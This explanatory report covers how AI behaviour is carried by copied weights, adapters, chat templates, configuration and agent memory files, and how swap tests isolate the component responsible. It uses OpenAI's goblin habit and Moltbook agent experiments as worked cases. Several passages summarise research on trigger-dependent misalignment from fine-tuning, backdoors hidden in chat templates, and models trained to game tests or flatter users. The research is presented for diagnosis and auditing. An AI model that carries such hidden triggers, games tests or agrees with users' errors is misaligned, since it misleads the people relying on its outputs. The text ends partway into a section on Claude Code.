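# How copying weights, adapters, configuration and memory carries AI behaviour, and how to trace and remove it

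## What a deployed AI system is made of, and what gets copied

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a language model, the settings, instructions and saved text loaded with it, and the software that runs the model and returns its answers. Most of these parts are files that people copy and share. For example, a developer publishes a model, and others download it, train it a little further, repackage it and pass it on. If one part makes a system respond in an unusual way, other systems with a copy of that part are likely to respond the same way. Removing the behaviour requires finding the part responsible, finding the other systems that have a copy, and correcting all of them.

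When OpenAI employees began testing the model GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent (an agent is a system that can act, for instance by editing files, as well as answer), goblins kept appearing in the model's metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company added an instruction to Codex to stop this. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* printed the instruction, which also rules out gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless the user's query calls for them. Gizmodo also reported on a post by Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran agents on GPT-5.5 with a separate program, OpenClaw. His chat logs appeared to show at least one of them using "goblin" in several messages in a single day.

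One man's chat logs are weak evidence of how often this happens. But Codex and Roth's agents had different users and tasks, and OpenClaw loads its own instruction files. The obvious shared part is GPT-5.5.

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which was a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with it as without. The instructions did matter, but OpenAI's explanation is that training had rewarded creature metaphors under them and that the habit then spread to answers given without them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it produced more creature words than GPT-5.4. An investigator who saw only the figures for Nerdy could have blamed the instructions alone.

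### Behaviour as a rate

A behaviour, for these purposes, is a tendency to respond in a certain way, measured as a rate over a stated set of inputs. The definition has to be statistical because a language model does not hold one fixed answer to each question. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws from those probabilities, token after token. One can write the resulting distribution as

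p(y | x; w, a, c, m, s)

where y is the output and x the input, w the weights (the learned numbers of the network), a the adapter if there is one (a small file of extra weights), c the configuration (settings and fixed text), m the stored memory, and s the serving stack, meaning the hardware and software that run the model. Now choose a set of inputs D and a test g(x, y) that gives 1 when the output shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. The behaviour's rate is

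R = average over x in D of Σ g(x, y) · p(y | x; w, a, c, m, s)

with the sum running over all possible outputs. In practice one samples some outputs and counts.

Much depends on D. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers from before and after GPT-5.1 came out, it found that "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. A 175% rise means 2.75 times the earlier rate, but the word could still have appeared in one answer in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The rate also depends on what users happened to send, so a change in the users could change it even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI later made a better-controlled comparison, tracking creature words during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

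The formula has four arguments besides w. The Codex instruction changed one of them, c, and left w alone. This is suppression, meaning that the behaviour stops showing, or shows less, while its cause stays in place. OpenAI published a command that undoes it. It reads Codex's standard instructions from a file on the user's machine, drops every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest.

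### The files

The table covers a typical open model, one whose weights anybody can download, and the agent that someone might build on it.

| Part | Who writes it | When the software reads it | How it usually travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The developer, by training | At start-up | Download of the whole model folder; conversion to another format |
| Model settings | The developer | At start-up | With the weights |
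| Tokenizer (cuts text into tokens) | The developer | Loaded at start-up, applied to every request | With the weights |
| Chat template | The developer, or whoever repackages the model | At every request | With the tokenizer, or inside the weight file |
| Sampling settings | The developer; the operator can override them | At start-up, as defaults | With the weights |
| Adapter and its settings | Whoever did the extra training | When the operator attaches it | As two small files |
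| System prompt (standing instructions) | The operator | At every request | Copy and paste; inside a packaged model |
| Instruction files | The agent software's makers, then the user | At the start of a session | As defaults, or with the agent's folder |
| Memory files | The agent, its software or the user | In later sessions | With the agent's folder |

One upload to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, is titled *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* and contains eleven files. The weights are split across four files, and a fifth lists which weights are in each. Another file names the architecture (Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba) and its dimensions, one holds the sampling settings, and the other four belong to the tokenizer. People who download the folder normally take all eleven files.

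Customers of a model such as GPT-5.5 receive none of this. OpenAI keeps the weights and uses them to answer requests from many products. For tracing a behaviour, this is much the same as each product holding a copy.

The chat template, probably the least familiar item, turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show who is speaking. It is needed because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models made from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a marker on either side of each user message, while Zephyr-7B uses a role label before each turn. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

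Templates can also contain ordinary text. In Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page for its training library TRL, the template of a small Qwen2 model adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant." to any conversation that begins without one. An operator who supplies no system prompt is therefore still running this model with one, and may not find it by searching their own files.

The template is also easy to copy. Hugging Face's main model library, Transformers, stores it as an attribute of the tokenizer, according to the company's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, and its *Chat template utilities* documents a function for cloning a template from another model. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the weights, tokenizer settings and template in a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that software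 that runs these files loads the template automatically, and that anyone with standard file-editing tools can alter it.

Sampling settings control how the software uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. A "top-k" of 50 limits the choice to the 50 most likely tokens, and a top-k of 1 always selects the most likely one, even if the operator has set other options to make answers more varied. The serving program vLLM applies the publisher's file of these settings unless the operator turns that off at launch, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. Modular, which also makes serving software, gives the user's own values precedence, followed by the model's file and then the software's defaults. The copied file therefore takes effect wherever the operator has made no choice. In *Update generation_config.json*, the user chriswritescode proposed changing such a file to stop a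 model from looping, but gave no measurements to show that the file was at fault.

Some files bundle the others. Ollama, a program for running models, uses a text file called a Modelfile, which its *Modelfile Reference* describes as a blueprint for creating and sharing customised models. A Modelfile must name a base model and can also include parameters, a template, a system message, an adapter and a message history, so copying this one file can reproduce most of a deployment.

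Agents add a layer of plain text. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A folder of eight text files defines each agent. SOUL.md sets persona and tone, and OpenClaw puts it into the system prompt at the start of a session. AGENTS.md contains the operating rules, HEARTBEAT.md contains the routine for each scheduled run, and MEMORY.md is for information that should persist. Nine of the thirteen agents had the default SOUL.md word for word but ran on five different models, so they shared text across different weights, the reverse of the goblin case.

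An agent that can write to its own memory files can alter its deployment while it runs. The default SOUL.md includes text encouraging the agent to update its files, but Wilson and colleagues did not let the agent edit SOUL.md because of an earlier case of personality drift. Some memory still accumulated without any decision by the agent or its owner. When a session grew longer than the model could take in, OpenClaw replaced the older part with a summary.

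The agent software is easy to confuse with the instructions it loads. In an example from Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a line in an instruction file that asks the agent always to run tests before committing code is configuration, while the loop that writes, tests and repairs code is part of the software, which this report includes in the serving stack. The thirteen open-source coding agents that Rombaut examined offer the model anywhere from 0 to 37 tools and use seven strategies between them for shortening a long history, so the same weights and instruction file could produce different behaviour in two of them. An auditor also cannot count on finding instructions in a standard place, since a survey of 2,926 code repositories by Galster and colleagues, cited by Rombaut, found configuration practices fragmented.

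### How a low-rank adapter works

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and produces a second model as large as the first. Using a low-rank adapter (LoRA) avoids both.

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one of them, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The trainer leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices: A, with r rows and 4,096 columns, and B, with 4,096 rows and r columns. The model then computes with

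W′ = W + (α / r) BA

where r is the rank and α a constant that sets the strength of the change. At rank 16, A has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers and B has as many, which makes 131,072. W has 16,777,216. The adapter is 0.78% of the size of the matrix it modifies.

The product BA is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so this small file can change every number in W, though not independently. A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so everything the adapter adds at that point depends on 16 quantities. This restricts the form of the change, but it doesn't mean that a small adapter can only have a small effect on behaviour.

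The adapter is stored on disk as two files, according to *PEFT checkpoint format*, which covers Hugging Face's adapter library. The weight file holds A and B for each modified matrix, and the settings file holds r, α and the list of those matrices. The weight file in Hugging Face's example is 6.3 MB. Someone who copies only the weight file has to guess α, and a wrong guess applies the same change at a different strength.

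The adapter does nothing without its base model, which the settings file normally names. But Hugging Face recommends this entry and does not require it, and in its own examples the field for the base model's version is empty. An auditor may well find an adapter with no reliable record of which base model it was made for.

While the adapter stays separate, an operator can load it, switch it or delete it, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes. If the operator merges it, the software adds the scaled BA to W and saves the result as an ordinary full-size model, with no separate adapter to switch off.

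### Exact copies, near-exact copies and descendants

An exact copy is identical to the original in every bit. This is easy to check by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents. Renaming a file does not change its hash.

A near-exact copy differs from the original only in format or numerical precision, with no further training. Most GGUF files are near-exact copies. The format's specification, *gguf.md*, explains that developers usually build a model in another framework and then convert it to GGUF. Hugging Face's *GGUF* adds that the format supports many quantised types. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and the rounding can change the model's behaviour. The converted file has a different hash from the original, so a search for the original's hash will miss it.

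A descendant is a model made from another by further training or merging. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are descendants of Mistral-7B, and a base model with an adapter merged in is a descendant too.

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that a descendant keeps nearly everything that matters from its base model: the vocabulary, knowledge, cultural defaults, memorised data and licence terms. The claim about vocabulary is the most secure, because a new tokenizer would require relearning the model's input layer. In existing models, Câmara measured only the tokenizers, and his other claims rely on other people's results. He declares a conflict of interest, because he founded a company that is developing its own language models.

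Behaviour can also pass between models without anyone copying files, when one model is trained on another's outputs. OpenAI describes a loop of this kind. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained creature words. Those words became more frequent in the model's outputs, and outputs of that sort went back into training data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI does not report training the same model without these examples, so how much they contributed is unknown.

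Comparing files would not establish that a behaviour passed to a second model through training on the first model's outputs, so the investigator has to look in the training data. Because that data is text, people can also search it and filter out unwanted material, as OpenAI did with the creature words. What the second model picks up depends on which outputs were included and how it learns from them, whereas a copied weight file carries over everything the first model learned.

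### Copying without knowing

Copying a file brings everything in it, because copying requires no understanding of the contents. If two systems have the same w, a, c, m and s, then p is the same for every input x, including inputs nobody has tried. Copying therefore keeps undocumented quirks, which would usually be lost if a programmer rebuilt a program from a written description. The person downloading a model can't find such quirks just by looking at its numbers, because the matrix in the example above has nearly 17 million of them, a model has many such matrices, and no single number stands for goblins.

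Even the developer may not know which habits a model's weights contain. OpenAI measured the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. The habit would have been in the weights even if nobody had measured it. Text files are easier to inspect, but few people open a default file that works, so a system message inside a chat template can go unnoticed.

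Copying the component that causes a behaviour does not guarantee that the behaviour will appear, since other parts of the system may differ. Câmara notes that much of the protection users see in large assistants comes from filters and supervising programs outside the model, so the same base model can behave differently through another access point. A model can also keep a habit that users don't see. For example, a user may see no goblins in Codex because an instruction suppresses the model's habit of mentioning them.

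## Finding which component carries a behaviour

A swap test changes one component of a deployment, holds the others fixed and measures whether the rate of the behaviour changes. An investigator can run one without understanding the model's internals. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate in other parts of the system. It is therefore a mistake to assume from the start that the weights are responsible.

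The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a set of inputs, and include some on which somebody saw the behaviour.
2. Write a scoring rule that another person could apply, and check it by hand on some of the outputs.
3. Run the complete deployment on the inputs and record the rate.
4. Replace one component with a neutral version and measure again. Put the original back before replacing the next component.
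5. Do the same with pairs of components.

For an adapter, the neutral version is no adapter. For fine-tuned weights it is the base model, and for stored memory it is an empty folder, which the investigator has to empty again before each run if the agent writes to it. System prompts are harder to neutralise, because a model's template may insert default text when the system prompt is left out. In the condition without a system message in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the models still received any default text from their templates. Checking the full text that reaches the model is therefore safer than checking the settings.

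The scoring rule needs care even when the behaviour is the use of a single word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs, so it compares a word's frequency with a matched baseline from the same genre instead of relying on raw frequency. An answer about a fantasy game, for example, may need to mention goblins. When OpenAI looked for other creatures in GPT-5.5's training data, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Some behaviours don't show in the output text at all. To score reward hacking, here meaning writing code that games the tests, Zhao and colleagues counted programs that passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones.

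### A worked example

Suppose that a shop's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that the shop does not offer. The chatbot runs on an open model with an adapter and a long system prompt. The investigator takes 200 samples in each of four conditions and gets these (invented) results:

| | Neutral system prompt | Shop's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No adapter** | 2% (4 of 200) | 6% (12 of 200) |
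| **Adapter** | 4% (8 of 200) | 41% (82 of 200) |

Removing only the adapter from the complete chatbot lowers the rate from 41% to 6%, and removing only the system prompt lowers it to 4%. An investigator who tried just one of these would blame whichever part they removed. The two falls total 72 points, although the complete chatbot's rate is only 39 points above the rate with neither part. An investigator who instead added each part separately to the bare model would conclude that both were nearly harmless, since the adapter adds 2 points and the prompt adds 4.

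All four conditions are needed to see what is happening. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both parts would be 2 + 2 + 4 = 8%. The interaction is the difference between the actual rate and this sum:

I = 41 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 33 points

Its standard error comes from the four rates p and the number of samples n in each condition:

SE = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n] = √[(0.0196 + 0.0384 + 0.0564 + 0.2419) / 200] ≈ 0.042

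That is about 4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 41 points. The formula assumes the samples are independent and ignores other variation between runs. If the 200 samples are ten answers to each of 20 questions, they give less information about new questions than 200 separate questions would. It helps to use the same questions in all four conditions and compare the results question by question, as Jarmak advises.

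The observed 41% is also far above what we would expect if the effects multiplied instead of adding. The adapter doubles the rate and the prompt triples it, so together they would make it six times as high, or 12%. With less extreme numbers, whether there is an interaction can depend on whether the scale is additive or multiplicative, so the investigator should state which one they used.

In this example the behaviour comes from the adapter and the prompt together, so the shop could bring the rate down by removing either one. But an adapter that looks harmless at 4% could produce the false promises again in another system with a similar prompt, and so could the prompt in a system with a similar adapter. Anyone searching for other affected systems has to look for both the adapter and the prompt.

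The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of components. For five components, testing the neutral system, each component alone and every pair requires 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 conditions, or 3,200 samples at 200 per condition. Testing every combination requires 32 conditions. Rare behaviours also need larger samples, because seeing a behaviour 0 times in 200 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

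### Weights and prompts in combination

Researchers have found interactions of this kind in real models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with security holes that no user had requested. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted misaligned answers, which in this line of research include praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

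Without a system prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for the 90% mixture and to 22.3% even for the mixture with only 20% insecure code.

An auditor would find nothing wrong with that system prompt on reading it, and almost nothing wrong with the weights on testing them with the standard questions. The rate under the coding prompt increased with the share of insecure code, which indicates that the prompt needs the altered weights to have this effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the corresponding comparison for another model. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, that model had the same rate of misaligned answers under all four prompts, 0.00 on one set of questions and 0.02 on the other.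 After fine-tuning, each of the three prompts that contained a cue gave a higher rate than the default prompt.

The cue can also come from the user. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip. A swap test that used only general questions could therefore give 0% in every condition and wrongly rule out every component, so the test set should include inputs that have already produced the behaviour.

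Weights and prompts can also each produce a behaviour on their own. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests. They tested both the original and fine-tuned models with no system prompt, with a system prompt to refuse harmful requests, and with one to accept them. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model accepted.

| Weights | No system prompt | Prompt to refuse | Prompt to accept |
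|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| **Fine-tuned** | 100.0% | 26.2% | 100.0% |

Suppose an investigator starts with the fine-tuned model and the prompt to accept. Removing only the prompt leaves the rate at 100%, and restoring only the original weights lowers it to 76.1%. The investigator might conclude that the prompt does nothing and the weights matter somewhat, but either is enough to produce the behaviour most of the time. The rate reaches zero only after the investigator changes both, so testing only single swaps can miss a cause completely.

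The prompt to refuse suppresses the behaviour, lowering the fine-tuned model's rate from 100% to 26.2%. Someone who tested the model only with this prompt would underestimate what the weights can do. An investigator should therefore remove instructions that forbid the behaviour as well as those that seem to encourage it.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

Wilson and colleagues studied OpenClaw agents on Moltbook by varying the personality file (SOUL.md), the model and the operating rules (AGENTS.md). A control agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default versions of both files. Four agents differed from it in personality file, four in model and four in operating rules. All thirteen had the same HEARTBEAT.md routine and ran for about 400 sessions each during the same week, so events on Moltbook that week affected them all.

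Changing the personality file produced mean post or comment lengths from 9.3 words (an agent called Oracle) to 261.5 (one called Explainer), compared with 91.9 for the control. Changing the model raised the mean to 215.9 words with Claude Opus 4.7, but only to 95.6 with GPT-5.4. Agents with different operating rules averaged between 66.2 and 93.2 words.

Wilson and colleagues wrote instructions that affect length into their personality files. They told Oracle that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, and told Explainer to give its long responses headers or numbered steps. They also told Oracle never to ask questions, and it asked none. This shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash follows such instructions, but not that personality files in general matter more than models, so it doesn't establish their claim that the personality file is the dominant lever on behaviour. The other two personalities,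 Contrarian and Mirror, averaged 122.1 and 84.3 words, a much smaller spread than the one between the models.

Wilson and colleagues varied both autonomy and memory among the four operating-rules agents. Two agents had permission to act on their own judgement, and the other two had orders to be cautious. In each pair, one agent kept its memory files and the other did not. The table shows each agent's question marks as a percentage of its sentences.

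| | No memory | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | 5.33% (Ghost) | 4.95% (Sentinel) |
| **High autonomy** | 5.05% (Drifter) | 18.56% (Maverick) |

This follows the same pattern as the refund example. Neither autonomy nor memory alone raises the rate, but an agent with both asks more than three times as many questions as an agent with neither. The interaction is 18.56 − 5.05 − 4.95 + 5.33 = 13.9 points.

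However, each condition had only one agent. An exchange early in the week may have set a pattern for Maverick's later behaviour, and a second agent with identical files might have behaved differently. The 400 sessions do not solve this problem, because each session could build on earlier ones. The no-memory agents may also have had access to some earlier text. Wilson and colleagues wiped these agents' files each session, but OpenClaw kept a persistent session for every agent between its scheduled runs.

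The number of communities each agent took part in is even harder to interpret. With high autonomy, the agent with memory took part in more communities than the agent without it (8 versus 5), but with low autonomy, the agent with memory took part in fewer (4 versus 11). Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost, the low-autonomy agent without memory, took part in so many because it could not become attached to a community without memory. But Drifter also had no memory, and it took part in only five.

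Another flaw in the comparison between the control and the model agents is that the short instruction at the start of each scheduled run differed between the groups. The control and the personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the model agents were told only to engage with the platform. The comparison between the control and Opus 4.7 therefore changes both the model and the instruction. The four model agents shared the same instruction, and their mean lengths still ranged from 95.6 to 215.9 words, so the model clearly can affect length.

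Because Wilson and colleagues did not test each personality on each model, their study cannot show whether Oracle would be as terse on Opus 4.7, or whether some models follow a personality file more closely than others. The study also covered only a week on one new platform. Moltbook hid the posts and comments of agents that failed its arithmetic challenges, so differences in the agents' publicly visible activity may partly reflect how well each agent did the arithmetic.

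### OpenAI's creature words

OpenAI began with usage statistics when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. The rise in creature words after GPT-5.1 had not seemed alarming, but staff and users noticed many more of them with GPT-5.4. When OpenAI broke the figures down by personality, it found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere, or (66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5).

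That ratio comes from ordinary use rather than a swap test, and users who chose the Nerdy personality may have asked about different things from other users. A third of the mentions came from responses without Nerdy, so switching it off would have left those in place even if it had caused all the others.

Goblin mentions also rose under personalities other than Nerdy. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, as PC Gamer reported it, they rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These are relative changes, so they don't measure how common the word was under each personality.

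OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same task, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

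Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that creature words were just more common in tasks with high scores. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward could have favoured that playfulness and made creature words more common as a side effect. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the score difference or the number of datasets.

The reward explained the goblins under Nerdy, but OpenAI had applied it only there, and goblins were also appearing elsewhere. OpenAI compared mention rates during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. This is close to a swap test, because it tests successive versions of the weights with each of two prompts. The rates rose in nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, a rise from 1% to 10% with the prompt would go with a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The second rise is easy to overlook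 because it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it is also tenfold. Training had changed the weights in a way that affected answers with or without the Nerdy prompt, and the prompt made the effect far more visible.

OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, perhaps partly because the model's outputs were reused as training data. A stricter test would compare two models trained identically except for the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

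In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it took effect at once but left the weights of GPT-5.4 unchanged. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words, but these two changes could help only models trained afterwards. Because OpenAI made both, if a later model lacked the habit, no one could tell from that alone which change had worked.

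GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the repairs came too late for it. The model mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI used an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex. The concentration of goblins under Nerdy had led OpenAI to the reward. But a behaviour that clusters under one setting can also have other causes, and here the cause in the weights remained after the setting was gone.

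The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports that people who used GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw were the first to notice the habit, and quotes one who wondered why their agent "suddenly became a goblin with codex 5.5". That user had accidentally run something close to a swap test by putting a new model under an existing agent. The user's post gives no counts, though, and other parts of the agent may have changed at the same time.

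An instruction that suppresses a behaviour can be a clue that the model would otherwise show it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who read the line against mentioning goblins in Codex's system prompt and assumed that the model would otherwise mention them a lot. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could test this by running the same tasks with the line and then with it removed by OpenAI's command. OpenAI has not published how often the model mentions goblins in either condition.

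### How far a habit spreads from its training prompt

OpenAI's account does not explain why a habit trained under one prompt should appear under others. Zhao and colleagues studied this in two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took four behaviours, one of which was to use the word "Goblin" in every answer, and trained each behaviour into each model under 15 different system prompts. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. They tested every model under its own training prompt and under the others, and calculated

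narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

leaving out any prompt that asked for the behaviour. A model that says "goblin" under every prompt has a narrowness near zero.

The goblin behaviour spread to most other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but did not spread under some other training prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that the spread depends on how close the training prompt is to the model's default state. To measure closeness, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model before fine-tuning, averaged its internal activity under each prompt, and compared that with the average under no system message. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

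To test whether the correlation was causal, they also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the behaviours under the playful prompt as before. The narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 to −0.1, and that of sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong solution) fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but that of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. In a comparison run that left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.0211, the narrowness of sycophancy still fell to 16.9. Distance from the default therefore seems to explain only part of the narrowness.

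These models learned from examples that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's learned from rewards, so the experiments do not establish why OpenAI's goblins spread. They do show that the same habit can stay confined to its training prompt or spread beyond it, so an investigator who finds a cluster has to measure which has happened. This can take a large sample. If a behaviour appears in 10% of answers under one setting and is 78 times rarer elsewhere, its rate elsewhere is about 0.13%, and a test of 200 answers without the setting would miss it about three times in four.

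## Auditing instruction files and stored memory

If replacing the configuration or the stored memory changes how often a behaviour appears, the investigator still has to find the passage responsible. Both are mostly text, usually spread over several files, and the operator may have written only some of them. Reading an instruction also doesn't show how strongly a model will respond to it.

### Listing every instruction

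The best record of a model's instructions is the complete request that reaches it, after the software has joined all the pieces. If the operator runs the model, the log should include whatever the chat template adds. A customer of a hosted model can log only what their own software sends, not any text the provider adds afterwards.

The investigator then matches each passage in the log to the file or line of code that supplied it. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a coding agent usually finds a file called AGENTS.md in the project's folder at the start of a session, adds it to the prompt and keeps it there throughout. The exact rules differ between agents, and a small change can determine whether an agent loads a file.

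According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code looks for instructions from the organisation, the user and the project, and for a private file with one person's preferences for that project. It joins these files instead of letting one replace another. But by default it loads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore stops Claude Code from loading the project's rules, and gets no warning. Two developers with the same model and the same copy of the project could see different behaviour as a result.

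Software updates can also change which instruction files an agent loads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to 18 September 2026. After that date, updating Claude Code could by itself add a previously ignored file to the prompt.

Some agents load files that people wrote for a different program. The table shows five of the thirteen open-source coding agents whose source code Rombaut examined.

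| Agent | Text or records it loads | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | .clinerules, .cursorrules, .windsurfrules, AGENTS.md | The user; the model can also create .clinerules files |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md and any files it refers to | The user; the model can also append to GEMINI.md |
| OpenHands | .openhands_instructions, .cursorrules | The user |
| Codex CLI | Memories from past sessions | A background process that uses two other models |
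| OpenCode | Saved sessions, when the user resumes them | The software |

.cursorrules and .windsurfrules belong to two other coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf. Editing .cursorrules to correct Cursor also changes what Cline and OpenHands do in that project. Five of the thirteen agents, including OpenHands, keep no memory between sessions, so an audit of their fixed text covers everything they load from disk as instructions. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model can add to its own standing instructions, so the investigator needs the file's edit history to tell the user's lines from the model's.

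A model may not receive every line in its instruction files. OpenClaw, the program that ran the thirteen agents on Moltbook, skips blank files and cuts large ones off at 20,000 characters by default, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). An instruction beyond the cut has no effect until somebody shortens the text above it. OpenClaw also gives each new agent a set-up file and tells the agent to delete it after use. An investigator who arrives later won't find this file, although the agent may have followed it when writing its name or persona.

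A first session, a resumed session and one long enough for the software to summarise the conversation may each contain different text, so all three are worth logging. Comparing the logs with the files also reveals instructions that are on disk but inactive.

### Instructions copied between projects

Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder of 26.3% of them. Of these projects, 3.4% had a paragraph that also appeared word for word in files from at least two other owners, and 1.0% had files that nearly duplicated another owner's. One set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 projects.

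These figures probably understate copying. A paragraph that one owner copied from another doesn't count unless a third owner has it too, and a reworded paragraph doesn't count at all. But projects with matching text may have taken it from a common source rather than from each other. About half of the projects with shared paragraphs also had text from a generator or a development tool.

Generators are a more frequent source than other projects. Many agents offer a command, usually called /init, that inspects a project and writes a first instruction file. Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of the instruction sets, mostly the opening line that Claude Code's version produces. Another 93 sets contained a block inserted by a development tool. In 44 of them, the web framework Next.js had added a warning that the framework might differ from what the model had learned in training. If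 a line like this causes trouble, correcting it in one project's file doesn't stop the generator or tool from writing it again.

In a sample that Zarzycki labelled with a language model, 74.0% of the directives in instruction files came without a reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. An auditor who wants to know why a line exists will usually have to check the project's version history. Owners also edited 81.8% of the instruction sets after creating them, so a copy may soon differ from its source.

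An audit should also cover copies within a single project. Of the 2,388 projects with both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md, 1,540 had a CLAUDE.md that just pointed to AGENTS.md, but 598 had separate content in each file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) measured how far such pairs cover the same topics by dividing the number of topics in both files by the number in either. The median was 0.929, or 13 shared topics out of 14. Two files on the same topics can still give different instructions, so someone who corrects a rule in one should look for its counterpart in the other.

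An auditor cannot assume that an instruction has the effect its author wanted. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which AGENTS.md files tended to reduce agents' success on Python tasks and raised the cost of running them by over 20%. According to Zarzycki, controlled studies as a whole report mixed effects on success and cost. An auditor can learn what a line does in a particular system by removing it and measuring again, which engineers call ablation.

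### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude's responses had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

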